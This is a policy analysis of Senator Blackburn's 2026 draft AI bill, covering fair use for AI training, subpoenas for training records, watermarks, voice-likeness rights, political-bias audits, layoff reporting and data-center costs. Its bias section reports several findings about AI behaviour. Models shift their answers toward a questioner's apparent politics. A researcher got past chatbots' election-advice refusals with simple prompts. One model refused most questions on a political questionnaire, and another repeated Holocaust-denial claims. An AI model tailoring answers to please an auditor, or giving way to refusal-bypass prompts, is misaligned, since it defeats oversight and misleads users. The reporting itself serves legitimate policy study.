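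Much depends on what counts as market harm. The trial judge in the 2025 decision that the Third Circuit upheld found that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough" (Ballard Spahr, 2025). If other courts agreed, developers would often lose, because they could usually have paid for a license instead. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the Third Circuit adopted the trial judge's reasoning, but Brinsa's more detailed account mentions only harm in Westlaw's own market from a product meant to replace Westlaw.

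Two California judges had sided with developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, and Mills dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta mainly because the authors suing Meta had too little evidence that its models hurt the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* says that both decisions depended on the facts of each case. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office had concluded that some AI training would qualify as fair use and some would not.

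The biggest cases are still undecided. Publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works are waiting for a ruling in their New York case against OpenAI (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over the lyrics of 499 songs. At one hearing, the judge suggested that AI-written "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

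The table shows how the same conduct would fare if it took place under Title XV.

| Case | Ruling on fair use | Under Title XV |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*: training on headnotes | Not fair use | Same result |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*: training on books | Fair use | Reversed |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*: scanning purchased books for training | Fair use | Reversed, because buying a book does not include permission to copy it |
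| *Bartz v. Anthropic*: keeping a pirate library | Not fair use | Same result |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*: training on books | Fair use, on the evidence presented | Reversed |
| Publishers against OpenAI: training on news and books | Pending | No fair use defense |
| Music publishers against Anthropic: training on lyrics | Pending | No fair use defense |

Like Title VII, Title XV would probably not affect lawsuits over earlier conduct. Developers could still defend past training as fair use, but the new rules would apply to new training runs and new output.

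Title XV only partly covers one dispute in the OpenAI cases. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers also object to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up articles while answering a question. Although Blackburn headed her rule "Training and inference exclusion" (inference means running a finished model), its text covers only copying to train or create AI. OpenAI could still argue that looking up an article was fair use, though an answer that reproduced the article would infringe.

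Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reported that the Justice Department told the New York judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability. Blackburn presented her bill as codifying Trump's AI policy, but it would end the fair use defense that his Justice Department supports.

### Title XIII: subpoenas for training records

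Copyright owners often cannot tell whether a developer used their work, because developers rarely publish their training data. Owners usually have to sue before they can demand training records. Title XIII, the TRAIN Act, would let them get those records before suing.

She would file a proposed subpoena with the clerk of any federal district court, along with a sworn declaration that:

- she has a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer trained a generative AI model on at least part of her work;
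- she wants the records in order to find out whether it did;
- she will use them only to protect her rights.

If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena. No judge would review it first, and the owner would not need evidence for her belief. The developer would have to hand over copies of her works from its training data, or records that identify them with certainty. She could ask only about her own works and would need authorization to share what she received. A court could penalize a request made in bad faith.

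If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the plaintiff's work unless it proved otherwise. This presumption alone would not decide a lawsuit, because the developer could still argue fair use. Under Title XV, however, it could argue little except that the plaintiff did not own the copyright or had given permission.

Title XIII does not require developers to keep records. A developer that had deleted its training data could not answer the subpoena, and the draft leaves unclear whether that would count as failing to comply. The title also sets no fee and no limit on the number of requests. A large company could build a search tool once and use it for every request, but a small developer might struggle to answer a few hundred.

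### A distilled model

Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Title XV would make it legally risky.

Elm is a two-person company that makes software for veterinarians. It downloads Redwood, an open-weight model, meaning the developer has published the model's weights but not necessarily its training data. Elm has Redwood answer 200,000 questions about animal health and trains a small model on the answers. Maya, who wrote a veterinary textbook that no one at Elm has seen, believes that Redwood's developer trained Redwood on it without permission.

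Section 1501 presumes that an AI created "in whole or in part through inference, distillation, or similar processes" contains the copyrighted works used to train "the AI". Elm could argue that "the AI" means its own model, which it trained only on Redwood's answers. Maya would reply that the exceptions refer to the training data of the "source AI", so the presumption must also cover the books used to train Redwood. She would probably win that point, because the presumption would otherwise have very little effect.

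Elm would then have to prove one of two things by "clear and convincing evidence". This standard requires a fact to be highly probable, whereas most civil cases require only that it be more likely than not.

Elm could argue that it used only authorized materials, because Redwood's license allows distillation. But Redwood's developer could not give permission on behalf of authors it had never asked. If the court accepted this objection, Elm would need evidence that the owner of every copyrighted work used to train Redwood had agreed, and it does not have a list of those works.

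**Elm has to prove that its model contains no protected expression from Redwood's training data and cannot reproduce any.** Elm could ask the model 100,000 typical questions and look for copied passages. If it found none, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests) would let it say with 95% confidence that the model copies in fewer than 3 of every 100,000 answers. Veterinarians ask the model a million questions a month, so there could still be almost 30 copied answers a month. Elm also could not recognize every copied passage without Redwood's training data. An expert might persuade a judge that such a small, specialized model was very unlikely to have memorized anything, but Elm would have to pay the expert.

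Maya would still have to prove that Redwood's developer had used her book. A Title XIII subpoena could help, unless the developer was abroad and ignored it. If she won and had registered her copyright in time, existing law would normally allow her $750 to $30,000 without proof of loss. A thousand authors with one book each could together claim at least $750,000, which would probably bankrupt Elm.

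The presumption addresses a real problem, because without it a company could train a model on pirated books, distill it into a second model, and sell only that one as clean. But Elm did not do this, and it would face a heavier burden than Redwood's developer if that developer had not itself used AI-written text. Congress could limit the presumption to developers who knew, or should have known, that the source model's training was unlawful.

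### Title XIV: provenance data and watermarks

Title XIV, the COPIED Act, would have NIST work with companies on voluntary standards for "content provenance information" and watermarks, and on methods for detecting AI-generated content. Content provenance information is machine-readable data about the origin and history of a file, such as a record of the camera that took a photo and the software that edited it. A watermark is information embedded in the content itself so that it is difficult to remove.

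Two years after enactment, companies that sell tools mainly for generating content with AI would have to let users mark the results as synthetic. Companies that sell tools for creating or editing other works would have to offer provenance data too. If a user chose to add a mark, the company would have to take reasonable steps to make it hard to remove. Title XIV would not require anyone to label AI content, so a fraudster could leave the label off a fake video of a politician. The marks would mainly help honest people prove where their work came from.

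The bill would prohibit anyone from knowingly removing provenance data to further an unfair or deceptive practice. Platforms with annual revenue of at least $50 million, or at least 25 million monthly users for three months of the past year, would be prohibited from removing it for any reason except security research. A large platform that automatically stripped the data when compressing photos would break this rule even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone. The rule has no start date of its own, so these platforms would have 180 days to change their systems.

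Title XIV would also bar anyone from knowingly using works that carry provenance data commercially to train AI, or to generate synthetic content, without the owner's express and informed consent. The user would also have to meet the owner's terms, including any payment. The same rule would apply to works whose provenance data had been unlawfully removed, if the user knew or should have known of the removal.

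For AI training, Title XIV overlaps heavily with Title XV, but its ban covers only commercial uses, so the linguist with her 5,000 novels could continue. The ban is also separate from copyright law, so fair use would probably be no defense, and the ban would matter even if Congress dropped Title XV. Owners could sue for their losses and legal costs, and the FTC and the states could also enforce the rules.

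### The arguments over training

#### Authors and musicians

Writers and musicians object that developers use their work, without paying, to build products that may compete with them. The *ROSS* decision strengthened their case because the court looked at what the finished product was for. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues that the court's reasoning also threatens developers of generative AI. Madigan wrote the commentary for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders.

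Anthropic maintains that it has no particular need for the music publishers' lyrics, and the publishers reply that it therefore had no good reason to copy them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Their argument fits the Third Circuit's view that convenience does not justify copying. But a developer could do without almost any single work and still need a very large collection. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) describes a filing in which Anthropic presented the lyrics as a small part of a training set with billions of other copyrighted works, and blamed users for any lyrics that Claude reproduced.

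Courts already rule for authors who prove harm or piracy, so developers can also reply that authors do not need a new law. But such cases can take years. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 and got its appellate ruling in 2026, and few novelists could afford six years of litigation. A fixed rule would be cheaper for them to enforce.

#### Developers and researchers

*AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that training on copyrighted material is fair use. Microsoft has made the same argument about books and news in the New York litigation, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. The usual reasoning is that a model learns patterns from a work and does not deliver the work to readers. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticized the trial judge for not engaging with similar earlier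 cases about plagiarism detectors and libraries that scanned books for text analysis. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from the writers' group Authors Alliance, also concluded that the appeals court had done "a disservice to fair use".

Rights holders answer that a plagiarism detector does not compete with the essays it checks, whereas a chatbot can write a substitute for a news article or a song lyric. This is a good argument about commercial chatbots, but Title XV would also cover tools that do not produce substitutes for existing works.

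The other main objection is cost. Nobody could negotiate separately with the owners of billions of works, many of whom cannot be found, so only rich companies could afford to try. Rights holders can respond that owners could sell licenses jointly, which a provision in Blackburn's December outline would have made easier. Restoring that provision and exempting noncommercial research would answer much of the objection while still making large companies pay.

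### Title XII: a right in voice and likeness

Title XII, the NO FAKES Act, would let everyone, not only celebrities, control digital replicas of themselves. It covers only highly realistic replicas of an identifiable person, in a performance that the person never gave or that has been fundamentally altered. It does not cover authorized sampling or remastering.

#### Duration and licensing

The right would last for life and at least ten years after death. Heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they could show authorized public use in the last two years of each period. They would have to file each renewal with the Copyright Office under penalty of perjury.

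Title XII also covers people who died before enactment, but it is unclear how the renewals would work for them. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so the first ten-year period would have ended in 1987, when there was no right to renew. On a literal reading, his estate's right would have expired before the law existed. His heirs could reply that Congress expressly included people who were already dead, but starting the first period at enactment for those people would be safer.

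A living person could license the right but not sell it. A license could last up to ten years, and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the planned uses. A minor's license could last up to five years, would need court approval, and would end when the minor turned 18. Union agreements that address digital replicas would be exempt from these limits. If an actor licensed a replica for a film, the studio could keep using it after the license expired, but only in the ways the license allowed.

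#### Who would be liable

Someone would be liable for making a replica available to the public if they knew it was an unauthorized replica or deliberately avoided finding out. Making one in private would not be a violation. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would not be a defense. Companies that sell general tools, such as an ordinary video generator, would not be liable for what their users publish, but sellers of tools made for copying specific people could be.

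An online platform would become liable only after receiving a valid notice or a court order. It could avoid liability for users' posts by removing the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible. Sites that mainly host users' posts would also have to remove matching copies uploaded later.

Title XII includes exceptions for news, public affairs and sports broadcasts, documentaries and biographical works, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. A film-maker could recreate a dead president's voice for a historical drama, provided the audience would not mistake it for a real recording. The exceptions do not apply to sexually explicit replicas.

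The injured person could recover actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or the following amounts if they were higher.

| Who published the replica | Amount |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company other than an online platform | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that did not | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |

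A platform that ignored a notice about one cloned song could owe the maximum damages after showing it 150 times. Courts could add punitive damages for willful violations. Record companies with exclusive contracts could sue over replicas of their artists, which would help musicians who could not afford to sue.

#### Mistaken removals

A platform that received a notice about a parody would have good reason to delete it, because it might owe $25,000 or more for leaving it up and nothing for deleting it. Title XII does limit this pressure. A platform that reasonably believed the material was not a replica would owe only actual damages, and anyone who sent a knowingly false notice would owe at least $25,000. A sender who failed to review the material in good faith would be treated as knowing the notice was false.

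These protections would do little for the person who made the parody. The only procedure in Title XII for restoring a post requires the user to sue the sender of the takedown notice in federal court within 14 days of learning about the removal. Even then, the platform could restore the post without risking damages but would not have to. Under existing copyright law, a user can usually get a post restored by sending the platform a written objection, unless the copyright owner goes to court. Adding that procedure to Title XII would protect parodists without weakening the right.

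## Political bias audits, job reports and data center costs

Senator Marsha Blackburn promised to protect conservatives and communities as well as children and creators. For conservatives, her March draft would require yearly audits of some AI systems for political bias (Title VIII) and let federal agencies buy only "unbiased" language models (Title XVI). For communities, it would make companies report the jobs they cut because of AI (Title II) and press data center owners to pay for the power supply they need (Title XI).

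### Title VIII: yearly audits

Every provider of a "high-risk" AI system would have to arrange an independent audit each year to detect "any viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation". A system is high-risk if its use poses a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security, for example in hiring, education or policing. The FTC would decide which systems qualify. The December outline from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office proposed audits for all protected characteristics, but the March version covers only political bias.

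Providers would have to give the auditor all relevant information and access to their systems, and report the results to the FTC within 180 days of each audit. They would not have to correct any bias the auditor found, even if the same bias appeared every year, and the FTC would not have to publish the reports.

Title VIII also requires yearly ethics training, but only at companies and federal agencies above thresholds that the FTC would set, such as $500 million in annual revenue. Those employers would have to train "all personnel", including cleaners as well as engineers. The thresholds do not apply to the audits, so a five-person start-up that sold high-risk hiring software would need an audit every year.

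Title VIII of the act would leave state rules such as Colorado's in force. A supporter quoted in Senator Blackburn's press release *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* nevertheless praised the act for resisting "blue-state speech policing and bias mandates".

Blackburn's office justifies the audits by citing a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures demonstrated by AI systems" (*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Most published evidence concerns language models and the chatbots built on them. But a general chatbot might not count as high-risk, because the definition depends on how people use a system.

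### Evidence of a political slant

Most studies find that language models lean left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared six models' answers to 1,540 survey questions with those of American Democrats and Republicans. A model with no lean would be closer to each party about half the time. All six were closer to Democrats on most questions (57% to 63%). On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the range was 75% to 82%.

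*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models through role-play and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, leaned slightly right on average, but its answers varied so much that the lean was not statistically significant.

Other researchers compare models with working politicians. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real ones. It found the models left-leaning or centrist, with a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared models' vocabulary with that of members of Congress. Democrats disproportionately mention "gun violence" and "minimum wage", while Republicans mention "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases", so a model's word choice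 can lean left even when it states no opinion.

Training data may be part of the cause. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ceron and colleagues, who classified the political content of that data and found that most of it leaned left.

### Why the measurements disagree

Results depend heavily on whether a test forces the model to choose. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked Grok and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and told them not to hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

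OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field test from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, supports that objection. In the test, 160 people asked ChatGPT about the midterms from their own accounts. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When it could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers shifted toward the user's own party, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation. But Sizov (2026) reports that Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, later used simple prompts to get around the refusals in the consumer apps, and that the recommendations largely matched his earlier results.

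A model's measured political bias also depends on the type of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared 66 models' choices on actual votes with their answers to Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. The models looked more progressive on the questionnaire than on the votes. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 84% of the Smartvote questions, so the researchers left it out of that comparison.

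Even a single questionnaire can give different results. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models on the same questionnaire in 300 variations of wording, language and answer format. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and format all significantly affected their scores.

Models also adjust their answers to who seems to be asking. In the experiment with 1,540 survey questions, all six models gave more right-leaning answers when the questioner appeared to be a conservative Republican, and the models that started furthest left shifted the most. An auditor who sounded conservative might therefore find less bias than one who gave no sign of their politics.

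### What an auditor could measure

National Law Review's analysis of the December outline asked who would conduct the audits and by what methods. The March draft requires an independent third party but does not specify a method. It calls for "a reasonable level of assurance", a phrase from financial auditing that means high but not absolute confidence. Accountants can provide this because accounting standards define what correct accounts look like, but Title VIII does not define viewpoint discrimination.

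An audit would work best on software that makes decisions about people. Suppose a program selects job applicants for interviews. An auditor could submit 2,000 pairs of résumés that are identical except that one applicant was treasurer of the College Democrats and the other of the College Republicans. If the program selected 30% of the Democrats and 26% of the Republicans, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor could reach that conclusion without deciding what a neutral political opinion is.

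However, Juniper might not have broken any law. Federal law bans private employers from discriminating by race or sex but generally not by political affiliation, although some states ban that too. Title VIII would require Juniper to measure and report the gap but would not make the gap illegal.

A chatbot that tutors schoolchildren in history is harder to audit. If a pupil asks whether the New Deal shortened the Great Depression, the auditor has to decide what counts as a neutral answer, which might be a midpoint between the two parties' views, the view of most economic historians, or a list of arguments on both sides. Paired requests would help a little. For example, the auditor could ask for the best case for and against a higher minimum wage, and check whether the chatbot made one case more readily or at greater length. But this would not show whether the two cases deserved equal treatment.

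Because providers would arrange their own audits, they could look for an auditor whose method gave them a good score. Blackburn could prevent this by having NIST publish a standard test for each type of system, with questions from simulated users with different political views.

### The free-speech objection

Reason (2025) warned that the audits in the December outline could in practice require AI systems to favor conservatives for as long as Republicans held power. Independent auditors reduce that risk, but the FTC's commissioners, whom the president appoints, would decide which systems needed audits and would receive the results. A developer might adjust its chatbot's answers to please them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance.

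Supporters can reply that Title VIII requires only a measurement and leaves the answers to the company. Courts let the government require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their products. This is a good defense of Juniper's audit, because the share of Republicans its program rejects is a fact, and rejecting applicants is conduct rather than speech.

The reply is much weaker for the history tutor, because people disagree about what a biased answer is. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought the reports would probably force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. Limiting Title VIII to systems that make or recommend decisions about people would avoid most of this problem, but would also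 exclude most of the chatbots Blackburn complains about.

### Title XVI: what federal agencies may buy

The government has more freedom to set conditions on what it buys. Title XVI would write into law an executive order Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies could buy only language models developed under "unbiased artificial intelligence principles". The models would have to be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity, indicate uncertainty, and stay neutral between parties and ideologies. The title gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as an example of a dogma that a model must not favor.

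In the same order, Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' AI models work. Title XVI stays within that limit, but Title VIII goes beyond it because its audits would apply to private companies, even those that sell nothing to the government.

A vendor could demonstrate neutrality by being open about any ideological judgments in its model. This is a loophole, because a model with an openly declared slant might pass. The vendor could disclose test results, specifications or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but would not normally have to disclose the model's weights. If a vendor broke the rules and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

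Agencies already follow similar rules under a December 2025 memo, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). They must ask every vendor of a language model for:

- its policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of essential facts about the model, such as its training, risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report biased or untruthful output.

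An agency can ask for more, such as the results of tests with paired prompts on political topics. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it, and any president could revoke the order. The main effect of Title XVI would be to make the policy permanent.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her main example is Grok, which agencies kept using after her organization and others warned the government that it had repeated Holocaust denial arguments and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Title XVI would not solve either problem, because it has the same exception for existing contracts and does not require independent tests.

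The administration has since softened its own approach. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, proposed a revised contract clause that keeps the principles but no longer mentions DEI, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Before charging a vendor for removing a model, an agency would have to give written notice of the problem and explain the basis for its finding. Title XVI, written three months earlier, requires agencies to give vendors time to fix the problem but doesn't require that explanation.

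### Title II: reports on jobs

Title II would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would have to count:

- employees they laid off, and contractors they dropped, because AI took over their work;
- people they hired because of AI;
- jobs that someone held during the quarter and that they decided not to refill because of AI;
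- people they retrained because of AI.

All four counts include changes due "in whole or in part" to AI. The department would publish the figures within 60 days of the end of the quarter and analyze the net effect on jobs twice a year. It would have 180 days from enactment to decide which large private companies must report.

#### Which layoffs count

Suppose an insurer employs 200 people to process claims. It buys an AI tool that lets each of them handle 25% more claims, so 160 people could do the same work. In the same quarter it stops selling policies in one state and its claims fall by 10%. It now needs only 144 people and lays off 56. The insurer could attribute 40 of those layoffs to AI if it counts the tool's effect first, or 36 if it counts the fall in claims first.

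| Method | Layoffs due to AI |
|---|---|
| Count the effect of the tool first, then the fall in claims | 40 |
| Count the fall in claims first, then the effect of the tool | 36 |
| Count every layoff to which AI contributed | Up to 56 |

The words "in part" support the highest figure, because the insurer probably could not identify anyone who lost a job only because claims fell. A company that feared a penalty would have reason to report all 56, but one that feared bad publicity might report 36 or argue that the tool had not replaced anyone.

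The reports would also miss jobs that companies never created. If the insurer's claims had instead grown by 25%, it would have needed 50 more people without the tool. With the tool, it could keep the same 200 and have no layoffs or unfilled posts to report.

New York State took a simpler approach in March 2025, adding a question about automation to the form that employers must file before mass layoffs. In the first months, no employer answered yes. Title II would probably get more answers because it carries penalties, but the answers would be hard to compare unless the Labor Department told companies how to count. Even then, economists would need to compare companies that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. The department could help by adding the questions to its existing surveys, as Title II allows.

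#### Who could sue

A company that failed to report could owe up to $1 million per violation. The Labor Department "or any other person" could sue for the penalty, which would go to the Treasury. A successful plaintiff could recover legal fees, so a union or advocacy group could afford to bring cases that the department ignored.

Such a group might still have trouble in federal court, where plaintiffs must show that the violation harmed them personally. The group could argue that the company had deprived it of information the law required the government to publish, which the Supreme Court has accepted as a harm in a case about campaign finance. Because "in part" is vague, even a company that tried to report accurately might have to defend itself in court.

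### Title XI: who pays for data centers' electricity

Title XI applies to private owners and operators of data centers that need at least 20 megawatts of power, and to companies that plan to have one within five years. Running constantly, a center of that size uses about as much electricity as 16,000 American homes. The Secretary of Energy would make agreements in which these companies promise to:

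- build or buy enough new power generation to meet their own demand, and pay its full cost;
- pay for all the new lines and other grid upgrades that their data centers require;
- negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and state governments;
- hire local workers and set up training programs;
- make their backup generators available during shortages where possible.

Barnes & Thornburg describes these payments as a requirement, but companies could refuse to sign. A company would lose whatever federal loans, grants, tax incentives or other help the secretary listed if it refused an agreement that the secretary had decided was necessary to protect other customers. The penalty could be heavy or almost nothing, depending on the list. A company that wanted no federal help could refuse without any penalty under Title XI.

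The December outline was stricter and would have made operators pay the full cost of all the energy and water infrastructure they needed. The March draft drops the rule on water.

#### Evidence on electricity prices

Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills because a utility may spread the cost of a new power line across all its customers, and because extra demand can raise the market price of electricity. The clearest evidence of higher market costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM pays power plants to be available when it needs them and passes the cost on to customers. In 2025 its independent market monitor calculated that demand from data centers, including ones not yet built, had added $9.3 billion to that cost for one year.

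Yet growing demand does not always raise prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity use had grown fastest since 2019 generally had smaller price increases. A grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, which lowers the average price. PJM's costs, by contrast, rose because power plants had become scarce.

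The promise to bring new power generation is therefore at least as important as the promise to pay for power lines, but it would work only if the new plants opened in time. A company can often build a data center faster than anyone can build a power plant and connect it to the grid, and Title XI does not require the plant to be ready first. Until the plant opened, the data center would compete with households for the existing supply.

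The agreements might also fail to protect customers if a data center closed early. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on a line and substation for a data center company, and plans to recover the money in equal yearly payments over 30 years. If the company went bankrupt after eight years, it would still owe $220 million, before interest. Title XI sets no minimum contract length and requires no deposit, so the utility might charge its other customers for the rest. State regulators, who approve most retail electricity rates, could prevent this by requiring a deposit before the utility started building.

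## The White House framework and the response to the draft, March to May 2026

On 20 March 2026, two days after Blackburn released her draft, the Trump administration published the legislative recommendations that the president had ordered in December. The White House's four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains no bill text. In it, the administration asked Congress to override much more state law than Blackburn's draft would and to place far fewer duties on AI companies. Michael Kratsios, one of the two advisers Trump had asked for the recommendations, wanted Congress to act "this year", according to Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*.

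### What the White House asked for

The administration wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It also proposed three more specific limits. States could not:

- regulate AI development, which the administration considers an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security;
- "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it;
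- penalize developers when someone else uses their models to break the law.

States would keep their zoning powers, including over where data centers go, and could still set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. They could also enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI companies, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers".

The framework's exception for children is narrower than the one Trump promised in December, when his executive order ruled out any proposal to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. The framework protects only "generally applicable" ones, and its example is a ban on child sexual abuse material that also covers AI-generated images. A state law against chatbots flirting with children applies only to AI, so a company could argue that the exception does not cover it. The state could reply that the law is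 one of the "particular laws to protect children".

The administration proposed no federal safety rules to replace the states' rules on AI development. It asked only that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand the most powerful models and plan for their risks, partly by consulting developers. If Congress enacted exactly that, OpenAI would no longer have to publish a safety framework or report critical incidents under California's SB 53, and it would have no federal duty to do either. In her office's 18 March statement, Senator Marsha Blackburn praised Trump for requesting federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty", but for the most powerful models, his framework comes close to what she meant by amnesty.

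### The two proposals compared

| Subject | White House framework | March draft | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law | Override rules on AI development and undue burdens on its use | Override conflicting laws on some subjects and most new laws on digital replicas | No |
| Liability | No "open-ended liability" in rules to protect children; no state penalties for other people's crimes | Duty of care for chatbot developers, a federal right to sue over any AI system, and repeal of Section 230 | No |
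| Copyright | Let the courts decide whether AI training is fair use | Unauthorized training is never fair use | No |
| Digital replicas | Federal protection, with exceptions for parody, satire and news | The same, in much more detail | Yes |
| Children | Parental controls, and age checks that may rely on a parent's word | Parental controls, stricter age checks for chatbots, and no AI companions for minors | Partly |
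| Speech | Stop the government from pressuring companies over content | Yearly audits for political bias, and neutrality rules for models that agencies buy | Mostly not |
| New regulators | No new federal rulemaking body | No new agency, but new powers for existing ones | Only formally |
| Data centers | Protect household electricity bills and speed up federal permits | Protect household electricity bills | Mostly |

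The draft and the White House framework conflict most clearly over copyright. The White House believes that training on copyrighted material is legal, but it asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. Title XV of the draft would settle the question against the developers. The administration did support letting copyright owners negotiate licenses as a group without breaking antitrust law. Blackburn's December outline had a similar provision, and restoring it would bring her closer to the White House, but they would still disagree over fair use.

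The White House framework warns about open-ended liability only in its section on children, so it does not rule out every federal right to sue. But it differs from Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft on misuse. Title VII of the draft makes a developer liable for a defective system that is unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". For example, the victim of a shooting planned with a chatbot's help could sue the developer under Title VII if she could prove that a defect in the chatbot contributed to the shooting and that such misuse was foreseeable. The framework would bar states from penalizing the developer for the shooter's crime, though it is unclear whether "penalize" also covers private claims for damages.

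National Law Review lists Section 230 as another disagreement. The framework does not mention Section 230, so the conflict is indirect. Repealing Section 230 would expose websites to many new lawsuits, and the administration had warned against rules that cause "excessive litigation".

The administration also trusts parents more than Blackburn does. It gives a parent's confirmation as an example of an acceptable age check. Title V of her draft would probably not accept that, because it would require companies to determine "reliably and accurately" whether a user is an adult. Title V also does not let parents override the ban on AI companions.

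The draft technically follows the advice not to create a new rulemaking body. But the FTC and the Labor Department would have to write new rules, the attorney general could write more, and the Department of Energy could recommend a new AI agency to Congress.

### How much state law each would override

Steptoe described the framework's preemption as broad and the draft's as more limited. The difference is clearest when both are applied to particular laws.

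| State law | March draft | White House framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Stands | Falls, because it regulates AI development |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Stands | Depends on whether its notices are an undue burden |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Stands | The ban on copying voices probably stands; claims against software distributors are less certain |
| A state law on chatbots for minors | Stands if it protects users at least as well as Title V | Depends on whether it counts as a general law |
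| An ordinary negligence suit | Stands | Usually stands, but may fall if it concerns someone else's crime |

Colorado's law is a hard case. It will require a landlord to send notices if software influenced his decision to reject an application, but not if he made the decision without it. The law therefore burdens the use of AI for something that is lawful without it. But the administration objects only to undue burdens and did not define "undue". A court might find a short notice reasonable but not a yearly impact assessment.

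A lawyer quoted in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* expected the rules on automated decisions in states such as Colorado, Illinois and New York to remain in force even if Blackburn's draft passed. Companies could not be sure that those rules would remain in force under the White House framework.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that lawmakers in states with leading AI laws criticized the call for preemption, while the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the proposal. In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, the think tank R Street Institute welcomed the preemption language as important for the economy and competition with China.

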